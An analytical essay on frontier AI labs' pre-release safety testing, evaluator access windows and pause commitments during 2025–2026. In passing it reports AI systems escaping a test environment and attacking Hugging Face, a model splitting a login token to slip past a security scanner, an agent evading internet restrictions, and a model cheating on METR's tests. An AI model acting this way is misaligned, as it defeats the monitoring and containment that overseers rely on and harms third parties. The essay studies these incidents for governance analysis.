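OpenAI tightened its rules in autumn 2026, after some of its models escaped from a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28) argues that a lab should have to produce structured safety documents before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Ideally these would be safety cases, the kind of comprehensive, evidence-based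 arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this standard an "aspirational north star", so it was not yet claiming to meet it.

On November 18, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. Before staff can use a model outside its isolated environment, testers check whether it tries to get around restrictions, partly by replaying records of real programming work. Before release, they run further tests, review monitoring warnings from the period of staff use, and bring in outside testers for the most capable models. If the evidence is too weak, OpenAI can stop the training or hold back the release.

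These rules set a standard of evidence but no minimum number of days, and OpenAI's own staff judge whether a model meets the standard. OpenAI published the rules the day after it released GPT-6.2 Astra, so it is too early to tell whether the reviews ever delay a launch.

Models that work alone for long periods make the testing window harder to define. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such model that misbehaved during limited staff use in ways the existing tests had missed. In one case, a security scanner detected a login token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later, so the whole token never passed through the scanner. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, and restored limited access once new safeguards caught most of them. Running the old tests for more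 weeks would probably not have helped. For a model like this, staff use is a form of testing, and the gap between staff access and public release may matter more than the length of formal tests. OpenAI could make that gap measurable by publishing the date of each review.

### Is it efficiency or corner-cutting?

Automated testing can do more in less time. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, based on the kinds of conversations people had with an earlier model. That is about one violation in 2,100 outputs. Measuring such a low rate by hand would be very slow.

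But some parts of testing are hard to automate, and a simple calculation shows how much they matter. Suppose testing used to take T days, and automation makes a share p of the work k times faster. The new time is

T × (1 − p + p/k).

With T = 180 and p = 0.9, the time cannot fall below 18 days however large k is, because a tenth of the work still proceeds at its old speed. To get down to six days, OpenAI would have to automate nearly 97% of the work. It could also legitimately save time by having more people work in parallel and by starting tests before the model is finished. It did both for GPT-4o. Starting early means testing checkpoints, so the results are only as reliable as OpenAI's claim that the checkpoints are nearly identical to the final model. OpenAI could check this with little effort by rerunning its automated tests on the final model and publishing any differences.

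A skipped test is the clearest sign of corner-cutting. The missing fine-tuning tests are the best example, since automation can speed up a test but doesn't justify omitting it. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI also stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. This was an open change of policy, so it is weaker evidence of haste than skipping a test OpenAI had promised. Some omissions are also sensible. For example, OpenAI generally applies its GPT-5.5 safety results to GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computing power per answer, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the difference could matter.

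Problems that surface late are another sign, particularly if a test that OpenAI skipped would have caught them. OpenAI's record on this is mixed. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI found and reported that it was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended, so the testing was finding real faults. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's staff did not learn that their models had broken out until Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to an OpenAI security engineer's talk covered by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Monitoring then seems to have improved. 日本時事新聞 reports that when another research model got limited internet access in September, the automated system detected it within 15 minutes. None of these models was publicly available at the time, so the incidents are better evidence of the quality of OpenAI's automated checks than of its testing before any particular launch.

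Those checks may also become less reliable. One of the main checks is reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that this method was becoming less effective.

Objections from staff are useful because the people who run the tests know what automation has replaced. Staff can still be wrong about the danger, and many employees who disliked GPT-4o's schedule expected the model to pass. Outsiders' objections are harder to assess. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with its level of hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them in that case, according to Fortune (2026). The model came out on the same day as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6,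 so OpenAI may have rushed the release, but the timing doesn't show which side interpreted the framework correctly.

Automation probably explains a good part of the fall in testing time from six months to days. It doesn't explain the missing fine-tuning tests, so OpenAI very likely gave up some safety margin in 2025. There is too little public evidence to tell whether it did the same with the 2026 models.

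### Nonprofit control did not prevent it

OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company, and the company capped its investors' profits, throughout the period in which testing fell from six months to days. So neither nonprofit control nor a profit cap is enough to keep testing windows long, which is a problem for the profit account. OpenAI also kept the same legal form, so a change in form cannot explain the fall. Competition did change, since xAI, one of the rivals the sources named, had not released a model when GPT-4 came out.

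Defenders of the profit account could reply that the nonprofit's board may have been less willing to confront management after it fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and then had to take him back. Both reports of compressed testing came later. This explanation is plausible, but it would mean that formal control matters less than defenders of the profit account assume.

How the nonprofit could have intervened also matters. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026) says that this committee now "supposedly" has the power to halt releases, and that directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions. Even a real veto works poorly against a tight schedule, because the committee has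 no obvious reason to block a rushed model that passes its tests.

This evidence doesn't show what another owner would have done. If ordinary shareholders had controlled OpenAI, testers might have had two days with o3 or two months. Finding out would require comparing OpenAI with a lab that has a different owner, a similar market position and equally good information about its testing.

### Some labs leak more than others

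It is hard to get equally good information about each lab. The number of press reports about a lab depends on how often it compresses its tests and on how likely each case is to reach a journalist. Suppose one lab cuts testing short four times and half of the cases leak, while another does it ten times and a tenth of them leak. Readers will see about two reports on the first lab and one on the second, and will wrongly conclude that the first lab cuts testing short more often.

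Ownership can affect how much information leaks from a lab. A lab with a public mission attracts people who care about it, and they are more likely to object when the lab seems to abandon it. Jan Leike, who had led one of OpenAI's safety teams, resigned within days of the GPT-4o launch and complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Published commitments also add to the bad press, since there would have been no broken promise to report if OpenAI had not committed to fine-tuning tests. Inviting outside testers increases the number of people who can talk to the press, so a lab that never invites any is less exposed to such stories. These factors make mission-bound labs look worse in the press, relative to other labs, than they are.

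Strict confidentiality agreements can make a lab's safety record look better than it is, and outsiders rarely know how strict each lab's agreements are. In June 2024, several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to exempt staff from these agreements when they warn the public about risks.

Comparing OpenAI with its own past avoids most of these problems, but its staff may have become more willing to talk after the events of November 2023. Anonymous reports are most convincing when the company confirms the facts, as OpenAI did with the single week of safety testing for GPT-4o. The reports are good evidence that OpenAI shortened its testing, but the lack of such reports about another lab is very weak evidence that the lab didn't do the same.

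More openness could worsen the imbalance for a while. OpenAI's disclosure policy lets any employee propose an incident for publication, 日本時事新聞 reports. The company has also begun hosting outside assessors on its premises, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists discussions with employees as part of their work. If other labs don't do the same, the public will hear more about OpenAI's failures than about anyone else's. The access dates that outside evaluators publish for several labs allow a fairer comparison because they don't depend on an employee deciding to talk.

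## How long outside evaluators had with each lab's models

Four organizations regularly test models from more than one lab before release. METR, an American nonprofit, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model deceives its developers or users. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies, and much of their testing concerns hacking and biological weapons.

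The usual standard for whether evaluators had enough time to test a model is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats 20 business days (four weeks) as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often get much less.

### The published windows

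miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the access times that labs and evaluators had made public by spring 2026. The author used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and only spot-checked it, so these figures are less reliable than the evaluators' own reports. They fill the rows below for GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the Claude models up to Opus 4.6. Most of the other rows come from METR's reports, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares nine labs on evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026.

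| Lab | Model | Evaluator | Access before release | Version tested and stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | An earlier checkpoint |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR | Not given |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 15 days | Early checkpoint, then the final one for 12 days; possible bug |
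| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | METR | Not given | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week | Not given |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | 7 days | An early snapshot |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week | Not given |
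| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI; CAISI; Apollo | 3 working days; one week; under 12 days | Apollo had two checkpoints and gave no formal assessment |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | UK AISI | Not given | Pre-release checkpoints |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | UK AISI | Not given | Early checkpoints |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) | Unnamed outside groups | "A number of weeks" | A February 2024 checkpoint |
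| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Two to three weeks at most | Safety filters off in each tester's field |
| Meta | Llama 4 (April 2025) | No record | No record | No record |
| Meta | Muse Spark (April 2026) | Apollo, Irregular and others | Not given | A version without safety training |
| xAI | Grok 4 (July 2025) | No record | No record | No record |
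| xAI | Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | Not given in the system card | Not given | Not given |
| DeepSeek | V3 and R1 | METR | Tested only after release | The public models |
| DeepSeek | V4 (2026) | No record | No record | No record |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 (2026) | None | 0 days | Z.ai commissioned no tests |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max (2026) | No record | No record | No record |
| Mistral | Large 3 (December 2025) | No record | No record | No record |

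Every dated window in the table is shorter than the EU's four weeks, and some overstate the time evaluators could use. METR nominally had 15 days with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. According to METR's timeline, it got an early checkpoint on November 4, 2025, and a newer one on November 7. OpenAI confirmed on November 11 that the newer one was final, then warned the next day that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report two days later. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch, but told miclchen or others that its real testing window was shorter.

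Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of that model because the experiments it needed would have taken significant time to develop.

METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days with o1-preview in September 2024 and seven with GPT-4.5 to about two weeks each with o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. During that period, insiders told the Financial Times that OpenAI's testing had shrunk to days. Both can be true, since a lab can give some evaluators more time than others.

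Anthropic gave outside evaluators less time. UK AISI had seven days with Sonnet 4.5, an arrangement Anthropic described as "fairly short notice", and eight with Opus 4.5. It had three working days with Opus 4.6, which came out on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The three-day window is consistent with Anthropic hurrying because of a rival, but it is a single case, and neither company has said that the other's launch affected its schedule.

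These figures count against the profit account, which predicts longer windows at mission-bound labs. Anthropic has the shortest windows on record, while Google DeepMind, part of a listed company, reports a maximum of two to three weeks, the same as OpenAI's for GPT-5.5. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because a maximum reflects only the evaluator with the longest access. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested GPT-5.5 for only eight days. A short or missing window also isn't always the lab's doing, because evaluators are short of staff. METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked the capacity.

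### What a week of access allows

Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators given one to three weeks with a model can usually find only the obvious problems. They can run public benchmarks and try known ways of getting around the model's safeguards, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the model, or repeat tests that failed for technical reasons. The main danger is a false negative, where evaluators miss a dangerous ability.

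Longer windows also have drawbacks. The lab has to assign staff to support the evaluators and may have to delay the release. Evaluators may also be left with an outdated checkpoint, as OpenAI's testers were. A lab could avoid this by freezing the model for the whole period, but it would then give up four weeks of improvements.

Calendar days are also a poor measure of effort, because five people can work 100 hours in two and a half days. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives no dates for UK AISI's tests but reports the hours that two contractors spent attacking the model's safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one of the harmful tasks, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none by hand.

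Giving evaluators more time doesn't solve every problem. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of tasks, in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The model often cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. METR also warned that future models might learn to hide misbehavior from monitoring, and said that checking for this requires deep access to a lab's internal systems, which traditional pre-release tests don't provide.

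METR has therefore begun to assess whole companies as well as single models. *Progress Report* (2026) describes one such assessment, in which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and to private information about how the companies used them. If these assessments become routine, a shorter window before each launch may no longer mean less outside scrutiny, but they are still too new to replace the length of that window as a measure of scrutiny.

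Some labs publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can download these models, so evaluators can study them for as long as they like and examine their inner workings. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists three reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025, all done without the companies' involvement. But evaluations done after the weights are published come too late to affect the release, and a lab can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

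### What the labs told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute also sent the nine labs a survey. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, while xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not. The part on external testing before release is introduced as having six questions but contains seven. Z.ai answered that it had commissioned no such tests, so it was not asked the rest of that part. The other four labs answered as follows.

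| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the lab commission independent tests? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How independent were the evaluators? | No financial ties to UK AISI, CAISI or METR | No answer | Paid, after checks on their independence | No answer |
| What was the deepest access? | A version without safety training | No answer | Safety filters off | A version without safety training |
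| What was the longest continuous access? | Two to three weeks | No answer | Two to three weeks | No answer |
| Who can publish the findings? | Varies; OpenAI must approve findings from before release | Evaluators, after Anthropic's review; Anthropic also writes summaries | Google DeepMind publishes summaries | No answer |
| Were there limits on use? | Yes, but higher than for customers | No answer | Yes, but higher than for customers | Yes, but higher than for customers |
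| Did the lab keep records of the tests? | Not if evaluators ask and it is feasible | No answer | No | No answer |

The labs' willingness to answer did not correspond to their form of ownership. OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered all seven questions, Meta three and Anthropic two. Anthropic also referred the Institute to its system cards, but the card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic's latest model at the time, doesn't include how long UK AISI had with the model.

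None of the four labs reported letting evaluators retrain a model or inspect its internal workings. All the access the labs described was "black-box" on the scale that Charnock and colleagues propose, meaning that evaluators could only question the model and read its output.

In the survey, labs also reported whether outside tests finished before their own staff began using the model widely. Meta said they did, and OpenAI said they finished afterward. The timing matters because a model that can hack or sabotage research is a risk inside the company before any customer has it. On this measure, Meta, an ordinary for-profit company, was more cautious than OpenAI, a mission-bound one.

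Labs also partly control what evaluators can say. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on private information. METR takes no payment for this work, so its main constraint is access rather than money.

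### Late and missing system cards

A system card is often the only public source for when outside evaluators had access to a model, so if the card is late, the public may not learn that they had little time until after people have started using the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, calling the release experimental, and published its card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, and its card is dated August 20, six weeks later. OpenAI, a mission-bound lab, released GPT-4.1 in the spring of 2025 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model.

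If a card comes out several weeks after the model's release, that is weak evidence that the lab put the launch ahead of its safety work, because a lab that has finished its tests already has most of what it needs for a card. The evidence is weak because staff may have finished the tests on time and been slow to write them up. The number of days from release to card is worth recording next to the testing window.

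Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model, so long delays in publishing one are now legally risky. The report must describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but the provision doesn't mention how many days they had with the model.

Recent model cards show that a lab can publish on time and still leave out details of its safety testing. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 is dated November 17, 2025, the day of the model's release, but doesn't specify any outside testing. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, and that the model's card did not mention them. Google reserves such details for fuller reports on models it considers new flagships, most recently Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's cards gave dates or durations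 for UK AISI's access to Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but not for Opus 4.7 or Opus 5.

### How missing windows change a ranking

Of the nine models in the Institute's index, two have a published maximum window, one has a confirmed window of zero, and six have no figure. Any ranking of the labs therefore depends heavily on how it treats the missing figures.

| Lab | Windows in days | Average if gaps are left out | Average if gaps count as zero |
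|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15, 12, 8, 5 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 20, and three unknown | 20 | 5 |
| C | Four unknown | None | 0 |

Excluding models with no published testing dates puts B far ahead of A and leaves C unranked. Counting their testing time as zero puts A first and C last. Neither method is sound, because the first rewards a lab for publishing only its longest testing period and the second assumes that a model with no published dates was never tested. That assumption is right for Z.ai but wrong for Meta, which named several outside evaluators for Muse Spark.

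It is more honest to calculate a range. If a lab reports windows for a share r of its models, with an average of m days, and no missing window is longer than M days, its true average lies between

r × m and r × m + (1 − r) × M.

With M set at 20 days, B's average could be anywhere from 5 to 20 days. A's average of 10 days falls inside that range, so the data can't show whether A or B gives evaluators more time. C's average could be anywhere from 0 to 20 days, so its data don't narrow the possibilities at all.

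The same problem affects a single lab's record over time. UK AISI's windows for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 average six days, if three working days count as three. Counting Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 as zero lowers the average to 3.6 days. Leaving them out would keep it at six whether Anthropic had cut the evaluators' time to a single day or raised it to a month.

The missing evaluation windows are also unlikely to be random. A lab has more reason to publish a long window than a short one, so the unpublished windows are probably shorter on average. Leaving them out then makes the labs that disclose least look better. For example, Anthropic can be criticized for giving UK AISI three working days with Opus 4.6 because its system card includes that figure. Meta and xAI avoid the same criticism because they published no comparable figure. Their evaluators may have had more time or less, and xAI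 may not have had any outside evaluators.

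## Promises to pause, and the pauses of 2026

A lab that stops training a model, or keeps a finished one from the public, gives up speed on purpose. Such decisions are the closest outsiders can come to observing the opposite of racing. Some labs have also promised in writing to pause under certain conditions, so outsiders can compare what they promised with what they did.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

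Labs put these promises in their safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The commitment applied whether or not other labs did the same.

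On April 15, 2025, OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI may now lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. "We may adjust our requirements", OpenAI wrote in the post announcing the change. It must first confirm that the rival has done this. It must also announce the adjustment, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

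The same framework contains a firmer promise that if a model reaches "Critical", the top level of danger, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. However, the clause about rivals also covers Critical models.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on February 24, 2026. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic admits of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in three situations, which mostly involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

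| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Delay as needed until Anthropic at least matches them |
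| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but "not necessarily delay" |

Anthropic kept the appendix in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8.

The two labs' clauses work very differently when a lab isn't sure what its rivals are doing, which is probably most of the time. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has been careless. Anthropic has to delay only if it can establish that it is ahead or that its competitors are careful, and it concedes in an appendix that it will often lack the information to tell. If three labs are about level and one is reckless, neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't in the lead and not all of its competitors have contained the risk. On this point, Anthropic's 2026 clause is weaker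 than OpenAI's 2025 clause.

In the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 review, one reviewer concluded that Google DeepMind had "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backslid on its own commitments. According to the review, all the developers with frameworks share the condition that "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

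### Why four labs weakened their pledges

The review found overall that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. The Institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. For OpenAI and Anthropic, though, anyone can check the finding against the two companies' frameworks.

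| Lab | Owner | When the pledge changed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mission-bound | April 2025 | A rival's careless release raises the danger for everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve |
| Anthropic | Mission-bound | February 2026 | If careful labs stop, careless ones set the pace |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a listed company | By June 2026 | No direct explanation in the review, but its chief executive doubted that one lab could slow down alone |
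| Meta | Listed company | By June 2026 | None in the review's findings |

Anthropic gave the longest explanation, listing three reasons for the change in a post accompanying its new policy (Anthropic, 2026). First, its tests had become ambiguous. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the protections that more capable models would need might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, according to which security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

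In public, the company emphasized competition more. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

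Anthropic also writes in its policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful lab pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". The company therefore dropped its pledge before it faced the pressure it expected. That may be sensible, because a lab will look worse if it drops a promise once keeping it has become difficult. But it also means that nobody found out whether Anthropic would have kept the promise under that pressure.

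Anthropic's ownership form gave its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust a chance to object to the change. Under the policy, the board approves changes in consultation with the Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake. Neither body prevented this change, and Semafor quotes a board member who defended it as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". If profit drives racing, directors and trustees of this kind should have been the people most willing to keep a promise to stop, even at a financial loss. Their consent is unsurprising if the mission drives racing, because the new text commits Anthropic to delay while it leads and lifts that commitment when a careless rival catches up.

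### What the labs held back in 2026

The labs weakened their promises, yet 2026 also brought several real acts of restraint.

| Act | Dates | Trigger | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations | April 7 to June 9, when a safeguarded version went on general release (63 days) | The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws | Not given |
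| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced August 18 | The Hugging Face break-in, and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical | "Great cost and delays" from the wider security work |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 | The same | Not given |
| OpenAI pauses training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 (11 days) | A containment failure | "A real competitive cost" |

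Anthropic's decision on Mythos is the only one in the table that a lab made before its models had caused a public incident. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic could have sold general access to Mythos but limited it to selected organizations. Since those organizations could still use Mythos and Anthropic kept releasing other models, this was far from a pause in development.

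OpenAI paused in August because of the break-in and because it determined on August 7 that Astra might have Critical hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company described its new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the attack.

Astra was the first real test of OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level, and the result is unclear. OpenAI kept a "significant number" of Astra training and evaluation jobs paused until they could meet stricter security rules, but let jobs that already met them continue. OpenAI could argue that these rules were the safeguards its framework required, in which case it was free to continue. However, OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, and as of August 18 it had not yet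 done so. At best, OpenAI kept its promise in part. It did not, at least in that statement, cite its rivals' behavior as a reason to lower its safeguards.

OpenAI paused training again in September after an AI agent in training got around its restrictions on internet access. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI promised to keep the pause in place until it had confirmed the fix and done more security testing, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It first stopped only the agent's training run and later stopped the rest, so the full pause may have lasted less than eleven days. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for developers kept running, as 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports, so OpenAI lost research time but little or no revenue.

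The same Beijing newspaper also reports that Anthropic paused non-essential training after its own models reached outside systems during security tests. No other source confirms this, and the article gives no dates, so the evidence is too weak to add to the table.

Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June doesn't belong in the table. It lasted almost three weeks, longer than either of OpenAI's pauses, but the US Commerce Department had ordered it on national security grounds under an export-control directive, so it isn't evidence of Anthropic's willingness to wait. The Institute notes that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone who measures restraint by counting the days a model was unavailable would therefore count both labs' compliance with the law as restraint.

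### How to score restraint

A researcher comparing these acts would need to record who made each decision, whether it came before or after an incident, and what the lab gave up.

An act that a government imposed should score zero, but an act can be partly voluntary and partly forced. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) mentions that in August both OpenAI and Anthropic were dealing with a formally voluntary federal review process whose details were not public. A lab that pauses while officials are reviewing its models may be doing so partly because they want it to.

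Restraint before an incident is better evidence that owners put an unusually high value on safety, because almost any owner would stop after one. A chemical company closes a leaking plant whether a charity or a hedge fund owns it, since the leak threatens the company as well as its neighbors. In the earlier inequality, an incident raises the deciders' estimate of b, the reduction in risk from another week of work, which makes waiting attractive even to people who care mostly about profit. Mythos is therefore stronger evidence than the September pause, and the August pause falls between them because one of its two triggers was a warning from OpenAI's own tests.

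The progress a lab loses by pausing is the hardest part to measure. A rough estimate is d, the number of days the pause lasts, multiplied by f, the share of the lab's frontier work that stops. By this estimate, a 10-day pause that stops everything and a 20-day pause that stops half the work both lose 10 days of progress. OpenAI's August statement doesn't give a figure for f, so a two-week pause of one kind of training could have lost between a day or two of progress and nearly two weeks.

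Permanent measures can use more of a lab's resources than a pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the model use it monitors. If such use took up half of the company's computing power, monitoring would require another tenth. Over 140 days, that would equal two weeks of the company's total computing. A list of announced pauses would not include this.

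Release dates offer an independent check on a lab's own account of how much a pause set it back. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 56 days after its previous top model, exactly its median interval for 2026, so the August pause had no visible effect on the schedule. The next gap, which included the September pause, was 75 days. The gap before GPT-5.6 Sol was 77 days and came before either pause, so the 75-day gap is not clear evidence of a delay. OpenAI's release dates so far neither confirm nor refute its "real competitive cost", which may have fallen on models that are not yet public.

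### The proposals for common limits

By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both arguing that the industry should slow down together. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer", and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. But he also thought the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was the need to build defenses, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). An appeal to safety can thus support either slowing down or moving quickly, which makes the mission account hard to refute.

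In November, Pachocki proposed limits for the whole industry, with perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word or word fragment that actually comes next at position i, its average loss over N positions is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ,

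and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. Lower values are better. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures. In the passage that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes, Pachocki concedes that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". That is a small cost, but OpenAI has already paid it.

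Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on November 30. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and that a lab demonstrate adequate safeguards before it passes each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) observes that their post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

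Anthropic replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text, and not what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterward. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

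Kaplan's other two objections concern how labs would respond. A lab could avoid the limit by changing its training in ways that worsen its loss figure without weakening the model. Or it could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Kaplan would therefore also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

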